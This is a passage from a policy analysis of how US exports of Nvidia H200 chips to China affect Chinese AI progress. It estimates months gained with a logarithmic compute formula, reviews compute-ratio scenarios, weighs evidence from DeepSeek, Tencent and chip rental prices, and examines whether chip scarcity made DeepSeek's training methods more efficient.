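| 600,000 H200s, no displacement | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 million H200s, no displacement | 2.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

By this measure, the H200s that reached China in 2026 were worth one to three weeks of progress once developers had put them to use, far too little to detect in published test scores. By contrast, CFR expects three million H200s to provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

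The same chips give a developer fewer months of progress when g is high, because each ordinary month then brings more progress. The two values of g, 3 and 15, are meant to cover a wide range. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year. At that rate, methods would have to become nearly four times as efficient each year for g to reach 15. A value of 3 would fit a developer whose compute doubles each year while its methods become 1.5 times as efficient. The global supply of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If a developer's compute grew at that rate and its methods became three times as efficient each year, g would be 7.5 and the 600,000 H200s would provide about a month and a half of progress.

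The right value of g also depends on what is being estimated. It is the Chinese growth rate when estimating how much sooner Chinese developers reach a given level, and the American rate when estimating how many months their lag shrinks. If effective compute grows threefold a year in China and 15-fold in the United States, the same 600,000 chips would bring Chinese models forward by almost three months but shorten the lag by only about one.

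### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that new chips are spread evenly across all Chinese data centres, but the country's position at the frontier depends on its best few developers. If one of them has 100,000 H100e and buys the 100,000 H200s that each licensed buyer could reportedly purchase, its compute doubles, and it gains three months if g is 15 or nearly eight if g is 3. A shopping platform that used the same chips to recommend products would add nothing to frontier capability. ChinaTalk estimates that China now needs only 128,000 H100e for training and research. If all 600,000 H200s went to that work, the formula would give a gain of 8 to 19 months, which is surely too high because companies could hardly stop expanding their services.

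Training time also depends on how many chips are connected in one cluster. At full speed, 60,000 connected H200s would finish a frontier-scale run in about 20 days, compared with nearly four months for 10,000, so six companies with 10,000 chips each can't train a model as quickly as one company with 60,000. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that China's domestic chips were too scattered and too prone to defects for the largest training runs. Scattering may be less of a problem now that Huawei's Horinger site has about 81,000 H100e, though one developer may not be able to use the whole site for a single run. A shipment of reliable chips to a single developer could therefore help more than the formula indicates.

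A single shipment also matters less as the rest of the stock grows. If China's other computing power grew 2.5-fold in a year, from 2 million to 5 million H100e, the 600,000 H200s would raise it by only 12% and be worth 0.5 to 1.2 months. A second delivery of the same size would restore most of the original gain. To keep the full gain, deliveries would have to grow as fast as the rest of the stock. A one-year licence can therefore have a very different effect from a lasting change in policy, even if the number of chips in the first year is the same. Some of the early gain may last without further deliveries, since developers keep what they learned from the extra experiments.

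The most uncertain effect is the feedback from AI that speeds up AI research. In the formula, extra chips give a one-time jump and leave yearly growth, g, unchanged. But g can rise if developers use the chips to run agents that find better training methods. Suppose extra chips raised it from 3 to 3.3. The developer would then gain another month every year, measured at its old pace, and after three years this would exceed the original gain of 2.9 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) describes such gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and likely to become much larger within a few years. They would also favor developers with the most chips and the best models, so American developers could pull further ahead even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

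### Unrestricted sales in IFP's scenarios

IFP estimated in December 2025 that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unrestricted H200 sales, that advantage would shrink to less than tenfold and might almost disappear. These ratios don't describe either country's total stock of computing power, because they cover only chips made in 2026.

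| American advantage in computing power made in 2026 | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic used at scale |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, smallest effect | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, largest effect | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

IFP describes these ranges inconsistently. Its summary gives only the range of 6.7 to 1.2 for unrestricted sales. The body gives both ranges in the table but attributes both to American companies using 4-bit arithmetic at scale. The range of 4.0 to 1.3 must be the 8-bit case, because 4-bit arithmetic helps the United States much more than China. Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, while the H200 and Huawei's chips can't calculate in 4 bits. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 at the low end is too small to matter.

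The no-export figures support this reading. IFP assumes that about 70% of new American computing power could use the faster arithmetic, which would multiply the American total by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3, or 2.4. Multiplying 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, close to the published 49. How close the advantage comes to the higher figure depends on whether developers can train and run good models at such low precision. When IFP made the estimate, it knew of no leading developer using such arithmetic to speed up the training of large models.

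Price determines how many chips China buys in the scenarios. IFP assumes that Chinese companies spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells, and that the Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies. For training in 8 bits, their money buys about 70% as much computing power as it would with B300s. A server with eight B300s performs 36 petaflops, or 36 million billion operations a second, against 16 for an H200 server, so a cluster of equal speed needs 2.25 times as many H200 servers. Servers make up 71% of the B300 cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%. Using the relative rental prices and power needs that IFP gives, the H200 cluster would cost:

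0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

IFP rounds this to an extra cost of about 50%. An H200 cluster would provide about 20% as much computing power per dollar as a B300 cluster that trained at 4-bit precision.

Inference is harder to compare. Nvidia advertises its Blackwell systems as 30 times as fast as the H200, but IFP attributes most of that to a test that favours Blackwell. It divides the 30 by 2 for number format, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for price, which leaves Blackwell with a 1.7-fold advantage per dollar. The networking adjustment assumes that buyers could link H200s in groups larger than the eight that Nvidia now supports. If they can't, industry experts told IFP, an H200 would deliver 2.5 to 5 times less performance per dollar than Blackwell when serving a typical large model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Many leading Chinese models are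 of this kind, so the range of 2.5 to 5 is probably a better guide than 1.7. The ratios in IFP's scenarios don't include these differences in inference.

In the scenarios, H200 production can also take scarce memory and packaging capacity from Blackwells meant for American buyers. China's total then rises while the American total falls, which shrinks the American advantage. IFP also assumes some continued smuggling of Blackwells, which would give China a little 4-bit capacity. The scenarios show what might happen if neither government limited the trade. In 2026 both governments limited it, and far too few H200s reached China to produce the lower ratios.

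### Why twenty times the compute is not twenty times the capability

Under the logarithmic formula, a country that kept 21 times as much effective compute as another would lead by about 13 months at g = 15 or 33 months at g = 3. With 4 times as much, it would lead by about 6 or 15 months. Cutting the compute ratio by four-fifths would therefore cut the lead by only slightly more than half.

Even those figures are a fair comparison only if both countries put their compute to the same use. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people, and the chips it uses to serve them don't train its next model. Several American companies also develop frontier models separately and repeat much of one another's work, so their combined compute overstates what any one of them can use. A country with less computing power could narrow the gap by concentrating it in one developer, though it would then make fewer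 independent attempts to find something new.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, with a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Copying published ideas and training on a stronger model's answers can allow such savings. Epoch AI thinks these methods can make up for part of a tenfold shortage of compute but probably not all of it. By the formula, a tenfold shortage causes a delay of 10 months at g = 15 and 25 months at g = 3. If copying had the same effect as reducing the shortage to threefold, the delay would fall to 5 or 12 months.

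## Whether chips are what Chinese developers lack

The estimates of months gained assume that a developer can use every new chip. If it lacks the electricity to run the chips or the money to buy them, looser export controls change little. Economists call the input that limits output the binding constraint, and only adding more of that input raises output.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 servers and has enough powered data-centre space for 1,500. The number it can run is the smaller of the two:

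servers running = min(servers owned, servers it can power)

| | Servers owned | Servers it can power | Servers running |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 300 more servers | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| 800 more servers | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 800 more servers, but power for only 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a developer with 1,000 servers has enough power for 1,500 and receives 800 more, 500 of the new servers can run and the other 300 stand idle. The constraint can therefore change from chips to power partway through a shipment. Real developers have more flexibility because they can partly replace one input with another. For example, good engineers can get more work out of each chip.

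### What the developers say

Minutes of a meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked in July 2026. He reportedly said that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" and attributed the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek thinks it trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months, with about a twentieth of their computing power. It has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

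The logarithmic formula gives a delay of 12 to 18 months for a twentyfold shortage of compute if effective compute grows 7-fold to 20-fold a year. The compute shortage could therefore explain the whole lag, although other shortages could produce a lag of the same size.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified them. DeepSeek paused a new funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments. His reaction makes a complete forgery less likely, but he might have reacted the same way to a distorted account. Liang also had a reason to blame a lack of resources rather than weaker researchers, since he was asking investors for money.

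In the transcript of the meeting that Momentum Works translated, Liang also says the gap in post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, comes mostly from a shortage of high-quality labelled data. He says the limit there is time rather than money or chips, and expects to solve most of the problem within a year, though in another answer he says labelling is too expensive for DeepSeek to match American spending. He adds that half of DeepSeek's core researchers now label data. Extra chips would do little to close the part of the gap that comes from labelled data.

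ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights Liang's reported remark that his competitors need Huawei chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang had little to gain by inventing this admission. If it is genuine, DeepSeek was short of chips, but the controls had not cut off its supply.

Tencent's managers have spoken about chips in public for three years, usually to investors.

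| Date | What Tencent said |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | It had "enough chips" to develop its Hunyuan model |
| August 2025 | It had enough chips to train models for several years |
| Late 2025 | Chip shortages were limiting the growth of its cloud business |
| November 2026 | The remote-access rule would slow its next model but not substantially hurt cloud revenue |

Tencent's executives usually qualified their reassurances. South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* reports that in 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also expected trouble renting AI chips to cloud customers. He wanted to move inference to weaker chips and keep the best ones for training. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that in 2026 strategy chief James Mitchell said Tencent's models could run on a "surprisingly limited number"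 of domestic chips. Yet ServerNews' *Tencent* reports that Lau thought the US rule could hurt accelerator rental, a fast-growing part of the cloud business.

A listed company has good reason to calm its shareholders after a new restriction, so its admissions of harm deserve more weight than its reassurances. Telling investors that the next model will probably take longer might help a company lobby against the rule, but doing so also risks alarming them. Tencent has said fairly consistently that it can run models for users on weaker chips more easily than it can train models on them.

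David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a Senate committee that leaders at Alibaba (which develops the Qwen models), Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Feith was arguing for tighter controls, so he had reason to collect such statements.

Rationing is better evidence than any of these statements, because a company that turns customers away loses money. In June 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were making corporate customers with heavy needs wait in line, according to a report cited by Fortune (2024). After Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number, according to Asia Society. Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwells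 in Europe to serve users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Moonshot's interest in renting thousands of chips abroad suggests that domestic chips don't meet every developer's needs for inference, even if Tencent can manage. Zhipu's cap alone doesn't prove a lasting shortage, because any company can run short of servers for a few weeks after a popular release.

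### What buyers pay

Prices are harder to distort than statements. In April 2026, the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips nearly doubled in China, to about 7 million yuan ($1 million), after a crackdown on smuggling, according to industry sources cited by the Russian edition of *Inc.* If buyers could easily have switched to other chips, a cut in supply would not have raised the price so much. By October, Tom's Hardware reports, a B300 rack sold for $2.8 million in China, nearly five times the price of about $600,000 abroad. Part of that price compensates smugglers for their risk, but buyers would pay it only if the machine was worth at least that much to them.

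Nvidia's own restrictions probably added to the pressure. It has reportedly told cloud providers worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, which limits how much more Chinese firms can rent. Chinese customers have also ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 cards, at least twice as many as it could make in 2027. They probably need fewer than they ordered, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they want.

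Rents give more detail. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company, collects rental offers for servers, most of which have eight chips. SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* reports that the average rent for an H100 server around Shanghai was 82,500 yuan a month in late September. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports that an offer for H200 servers in the north-west reached 132,000 yuan a month on 9 October, or about 23 yuan ($3.40) per chip-hour. Rents were rising even for the A100, a chip from 2020.

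Huawei's chips rent for about as much as Nvidia's H100 per unit of computing power. SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reports a quote of 66,000 yuan a month for each server in an Ascend 910C cluster. If those servers have eight chips, the rent is about 10,700 yuan a month per H100-equivalent, compared with 10,300 for the H100 itself. Huawei's software is weaker, so owners of its chips could hardly ask that much unless computing power of every kind was scarce.

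In the same report, one customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for H100 servers on a three-month lease, 18% above the top of the normal range, and found none. But the H800 was getting cheaper. It rented for 69,000 yuan, compared with 76,000 in an August contract in another region. The H800's main weakness is its slower connections between chips, so renters may lack chips that work well in large clusters more than they lack raw computing power.

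SMM's figures are mostly asking prices, and the company warns that some of the highest are unconfirmed by completed deals. Rising rents could also reflect a worldwide AI boom. The difference between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence about the controls. For the B300, that difference is much larger than Chinese rents alone would suggest.

### How much money limits them

Not every developer can pay such prices. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that the two American companies' revenue reached an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, which implies around $10 billion a year for the six Chinese companies combined. A chip shortage probably explains part of the difference by forcing companies to turn away customers. Fierce competition explains some of it too. Liang expects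 a price war and says that China has far too many companies building the same kind of model.

AI revenue understates what the largest Chinese companies can spend, because games, advertising and online shopping pay for much of their investment. Tencent (2025) reported that it cut capital spending by 24% to 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, although it had 102.4 billion yuan in cash after subtracting its debts. It had enough money to expand its cloud business that year, but it said chip shortages were holding that business back.

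A year later Tencent's capital spending was six times as high, at 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion). The loosening of January 2026 can't explain much of the increase, because the 10,000 or so H200s that Tencent received would have cost about 1.8 billion yuan at the reported price. Most of the money must have gone to other equipment, some of it at inflated prices. The spending has also begun to strain Tencent's finances. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* reports that free cash flow for the quarter was negative 69.1 billion yuan, and would have been positive without advance payments for computing power.

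For DeepSeek, money looks like a tighter limit. The largest models now use about 800 billion active weights, Liang reportedly said, and DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. That funding came to more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The claim seems too strong for a single rented run. With 35 trillion tokens of training data, as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, the run would require:

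6 × 800 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations

H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 118 million chip-hours. Renting them at SMM's average price would cost about 1.7 billion yuan, or 3% of the funding. If the final run used a tenth of the project's computing power, roughly the share at OpenAI and Zhipu, the whole project would cost about a third of the funding.

Finding the chips would be harder. To finish the run in three months, DeepSeek would need about 55,000 H100s, nearly three times what it has. The offers in SMM's reports are for a few hundred servers at most. At September's prices of 4 million to 6 million yuan per eight chips, buying that many H200s would cost 28 billion to 41 billion yuan, leaving little money for experiments. So Liang's claim is much more plausible if DeepSeek has to buy its chips at Chinese prices.

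This is why money and chips are hard to separate. The official price of eight H200s was about 1.5 million yuan, so a developer who could buy them freely would get roughly three times as many for the same budget. The real multiple is somewhat lower because the official price doesn't include the rest of the server. Looser controls can therefore also help a company that is short of money, as long as Beijing lets the chips in.

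### Power, buildings and organisation

Jason Hsu, also of the Hudson Institute, argues in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that no single chip decides the competition any longer. He says companies can run finished models on weaker chips if they have enough of them, and China can adapt its systems to the hardware it gets. In his view, the binding constraints are now electricity, data centres, cooling, networks and the ability to fit AI into organisations, so restricting a chip like the H200 is "more like a speed bump than a roadblock".

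Some of the market evidence supports him. SMM's *Index consolidates, with delivery premiums for liquid-cooled data centers and servers* describes a shortage of data-centre space in eastern China in September 2026, long waits for cabinets and power equipment, and cluster deliveries delayed until the fourth quarter. Newer chips make these problems worse because they need more electricity and often liquid cooling.

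Other parts of China have spare data center capacity. SMM also describes a site in southern China with 8,000 finished cabinets, which the owner can upgrade to 20 kilowatts each. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the upgraded site could hold 128,000 of the chips, slightly more than all the licensed H200s that reached China in 2026. Empty racks are also reportedly common in the part of Inner Mongolia where Huawei has its site. Shortages of power and space could delay a very large cluster near Shanghai, but they would hardly have stopped China from using the H200s it imported in 2026. Feith counts energy and engineers among China's strengths and calls computing power its main weakness.

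A shortage of skilled people doesn't seem to be the main limit either. Liang says the shortage of AI talent has already eased considerably, and he expects the kind of shortage every young industry has, which training fixes in two or three years. Spreading people and chips across too many companies may be the bigger problem. If China ends up with three or four serious developers, as he predicts, each would have more people and chips without any imports.

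Hsu's argument is much stronger for deployment than for training. He gives no measurements showing that power or organisation limits Chinese developers more than chips do, and he accepts that restricting the H200 can slow China in the short run. He also wants Washington to keep controlling advanced training systems and very large clusters, which would make little sense if chips no longer mattered there. Tencent's managers make nearly the same distinction when they say that domestic chips can handle inference but the remote-access rule will delay their next model.

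### Whether AI progress has levelled off

The Brookings Institution, another American think tank, published a different argument for loosening in February 2026, titled *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. The article says strict controls make sense if more computing power will soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, because delaying China by a few years could then give the United States a permanent lead. But it claims AI scaling seems to have "hit a wall", with only modest gains from larger models. It says the leading models have become nearly interchangeable, and that future progress will come from useful applications. Controls would then cost American companies their sales in China for little benefit.

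If progress had levelled off in this way, extra chips would also do less to improve frontier capability in China. In the logarithmic formula, b would have fallen close to zero, so even a large increase in compute would barely raise a model's score. Chinese developers would catch up whether or not they imported chips, because the frontier would have stopped advancing. Imported chips would still help them serve more users.

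Measurements since February count against the premise. In October 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, so it would have caught up if they had stopped improving. The result also contradicts the claim that leading models are interchangeable, at least for cyber work. The comparison covers only one field and doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute.

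Revenue growth is also consistent with continued progress. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a faster pace than in either of the two previous years. This is weaker evidence, because companies can earn more by building better products around the same models, as Brookings expected.

Brookings also cited Zhipu's GLM-5, which it described as relying entirely on Chinese chips, as proof that controls achieve little. But Zhipu still uses Nvidia chips. Training one model on Chinese chips also wouldn't show that Zhipu has enough of them, and only weeks earlier Zhipu had restricted sign-ups because it lacked servers.

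Extra chips speed up Chinese developers if more compute still produces better models and the developers can't get as much compute as they would use. Brookings could be right that superintelligence is still far away, even though models have kept improving, but neither condition depends on how close it is.

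## Whether scarcity makes algorithms more efficient

Some critics of export controls accept that Chinese developers are short of chips but think the shortage helps them. They argue that engineers who can't buy more computing power look for methods that need less of it, and that China ends up further ahead than it would have been with free access to chips. If they are right, loosening the controls would slow Chinese AI down by removing the pressure to find such methods. Del Sozzo and colleagues make a milder version of this claim when they call DeepSeek's models an example of "countering restrictions with innovation".

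### What the claim requires

Controls backfire only if scarcity improves a developer's methods enough to more than make up for the missing chips. If controls halve the developer's compute, its methods must become twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been just to keep its effective compute the same.

Suppose a developer would have 100 units of compute without controls, and a year of ordinary progress makes its methods three times as efficient.

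| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Controls, ordinary progress | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Controls, scarcity improves methods somewhat | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Controls backfire | 50 | 7 | 350 |
| Controls leave too few chips for experiments | 50 | 2.5 | 125 |

If efficiency rises to 4, scarcity has made the engineers more inventive, but the developer is still a third worse off. Examples of clever engineering under export controls are equally consistent with this case and with one in which the controls backfire.

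The claim is more plausible over a long period. If scarcity made efficiency grow 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and compute stayed at half of what it would have been, the extra efficiency would make up for the lost compute after about four and a half years. It would take longer if the chip shortage kept getting worse.

### What DeepSeek reported

People who make the backfire claim usually cite DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and the reasoning model R1, released a month later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, on which OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%.

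| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, refinement | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1, preparing training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

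DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, so the dollar figures don't show what the company spent. The V3 figures also leave out earlier research and trial runs. R1's $294,000 leaves out the cost of V3, its base model, and of trials with a smaller model on A100s. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took 10% to 23% of spending on compute for research and development. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3 cost about $24 million to $56 million in compute.

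*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open American model, suggests how much such totals can omit. The model's developers tried four settings for one stage of refinement, using 256 chips for 36 hours on each. These trials took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reports for all of V3's refinement.

The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 is believable, although some people doubted that the model could have been trained so cheaply. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for the compute that a model of V3's size needs and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours. The paper concludes that V3 follows the usual relationship between a model's size, its data and its training compute.

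### Where the savings came from

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. That is 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as comparable or worse.

Most of the difference comes from a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the model into sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, estimates that training took about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Both developers trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so this tenfold difference accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold saving in chip-hours.

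This design sends every token between experts on different chips, so slow connections were hardly a reason to choose it. In V3, moving the data would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. The H800 made the problem worse, because Nvidia had cut the speed of its links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Much of DeepSeek's engineering went into keeping the chips busy despite the slow transfers.

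| Design choice | What it does | Connection with the H800 |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Avoids splitting single calculations across chips, which needs very fast links | A direct answer to the slower links |
| At most four servers per token | Reduces traffic between servers | Adapted to the H800's link speeds, but useful elsewhere |
| DualPipe, a scheduling method | Moves data while the chips calculate | Hides slow links, but also useful on H100s |
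| Training in 8-bit numbers | Doubles arithmetic speed in theory and halves some of the traffic | Useful on any Hopper chip |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what the model stores about earlier text | Saves memory on any chip |
| Mixture of experts | Cuts the arithmetic per token | Makes slow links a bigger problem |

DeepSeek's engineers fitted the model closely to the hardware, as the limit of four servers shows. V3 sends each token to eight specialised experts, which could be in eight different servers. The network between servers carries 50 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with about 160 in practice within a server. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token's experts to four servers, sent the token to each server once, and passed it on over the faster internal links. This at least halves the traffic between servers in the worst case.

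Export controls clearly influenced this work. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. A company with so few chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. Meta had far more chips and chose a simpler design that used much more compute, which is some evidence that developers are less careful with compute when they have plenty of it.

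DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's weaknesses mostly recovered performance that an H100 would have provided without the extra work. During training, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled data transfers, leaving fewer for the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek also wrote software that scales small groups of numbers separately, which keeps 8-bit training accurate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do this in hardware, so a developer who could buy them would soon have needed the software less.

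### How unusual the savings were

AI training methods improve quickly with or without export controls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Other estimates are higher, and three to six times a year is a reasonable but uncertain central range.

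At that rate, methods should have become 1.6 to 2.1 times as efficient in the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3, and an elevenfold saving in compute would take 16 to 26 months. But Llama 3.1 is a poor measure of the best methods of mid-2024, because Meta chose not to use mixtures of experts, a well-known way to save compute. DeepSeek's report cites work on mixtures of experts from 2017 and 2021, before the first chip controls. DeepSeek improved the design considerably but did not have to invent it in response to chip scarcity.

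Developers that don't face DeepSeek's restrictions have also trained models cheaply. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the reported chip-hours for several models. The Olmo 3 figure below is its reported cost of $2.75 million divided by $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Developer | Chip | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | H100 | 30.8 million |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | H200 | About 6 million |
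| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | H800 | 2.8 million |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | H100 | 2.1 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | H100 | About 1.4 million |

The table shows that companies not under export controls also train models with little compute. OpenAI had one of the largest supplies of chips in the world and still trained gpt-oss with fewer chip-hours than V3 took. Even a well-supplied developer has a reason to save compute, because it can use what it saves on the next model. The table doesn't rank developers by efficiency, because the models differ in size, ability and release date.

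DeepSeek's history doesn't show how much the controls contributed to its efficiency. The company was founded in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier record for comparison. It also had unusually good engineers, who might have found many of the same methods even with more chips.

### Forks and research topics after new controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a wider response among programmers and researchers. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code in collections called repositories. To "fork" a repository is to make a copy that one can change. The researchers counted forks around four dates:

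- 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, became law
- 7 October 2022, the first broad controls on advanced chips
- 17 October 2023, the tightening that restricted the H800
- 2 December 2024, a further revision of the export rules.

For each policy date, the researchers examined a five-week window and used the week before the policy as the baseline. Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the group they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight repositories. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted computing power. In a further comparison, they subtracted the change in other kinds of repository to allow for anything that affected Chinese programming in general.

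The division into Chinese and American forks is crude. Jin and colleagues assigned every fork made through hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub normally records events in Universal Time. If they used those times, their Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. It also covers 18 hours, compared with six for the American group. The longer period alone could make a worldwide rise in forks look about three times as large in the Chinese group, though not 12 times.

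Other events could also explain part of the increase. The baseline week for the October 2022 controls falls in China's National Day holiday, when many programmers are away, so activity would have risen afterwards anyway. Subtracting activity in other repositories should remove much of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last policy date, and a popular new model attracts forks regardless of export policy. With only four dates, one such coincidence can change the average considerably, even though the data cover many repositories.

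The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics: model compression, and efficiency in fine-tuning, inference, training, memory use and small devices. After the 2022 controls, Chinese output on these topics grew relative to American output.

That is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the comparison is based on the number of contributions, not their share of each country's research. Suppose Chinese researchers write 100 papers on efficiency out of 1,000, and later 200 out of 2,000, while the American numbers stay the same. The measured Chinese lead grows by 100 papers even though efficiency still makes up a tenth of Chinese research. Jin and colleagues also report that China's AI publications grew sharply relative to America's.

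Forks and topics, even if measured perfectly, are weak evidence of capability. Forking a repository takes seconds, and many people never change the copy. A paper on compression may help someone run an existing model on a phone without making the best Chinese model any better. More forks could even be a sign of harm, if developers who lacked the chips to train their own models had to adapt someone else's. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, and these are consistent with the controls having encouraged open, efficient AI while slowing China's progress at the frontier.

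### Whether cheaper methods replace chips

A better method can replace chips when the goal is fixed. With a method three times as efficient, a developer can train a model as good as V3 with a third of the compute. But frontier developers usually use the saved compute to train a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach an existing level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the compute it has. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first.

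DeepSeek published V3's methods and much of the software behind them, so American companies could use them too. If an American company has 20 times DeepSeek's compute and both adopt a method that triples efficiency, both advance, but the American company still has 20 times as much effective compute. The method speeds up Chinese AI without giving China a lasting advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that technical leads last only months. If so, any efficiency lead that scarcity gave Chinese developers would also last only months. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, so knowledge does spread in both directions.

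Better hardware also makes an efficient model more useful. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could answer one user if data transfers set the limit. With network links of 50 gigabytes a second, each exchange of data between experts takes about 121 microseconds for the two transfers it involves. DeepSeek's scheduling doubles that time for each layer, and V3 has 61 layers:

2 × 121 microseconds × 61 ≈ 14.8 milliseconds per token

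That allows about 67 tokens a second. On a system that links 72 Blackwell chips at 900 gigabytes a second, the same model could in theory produce about 1,200. Nobody had tested the second figure, and real systems fall short of both. Still, the theoretical limit is about 18 times higher for the same model, and DeepSeek could not make up that difference through better methods alone.

DeepSeek's training savings also depended on good chips. V3's training method uses an 8-bit number format that Nvidia's Hopper chips support in hardware but the older A100 doesn't. Without the legal sales of Hopper-generation H800s in 2023, DeepSeek would have needed a different and probably slower way to train V3.

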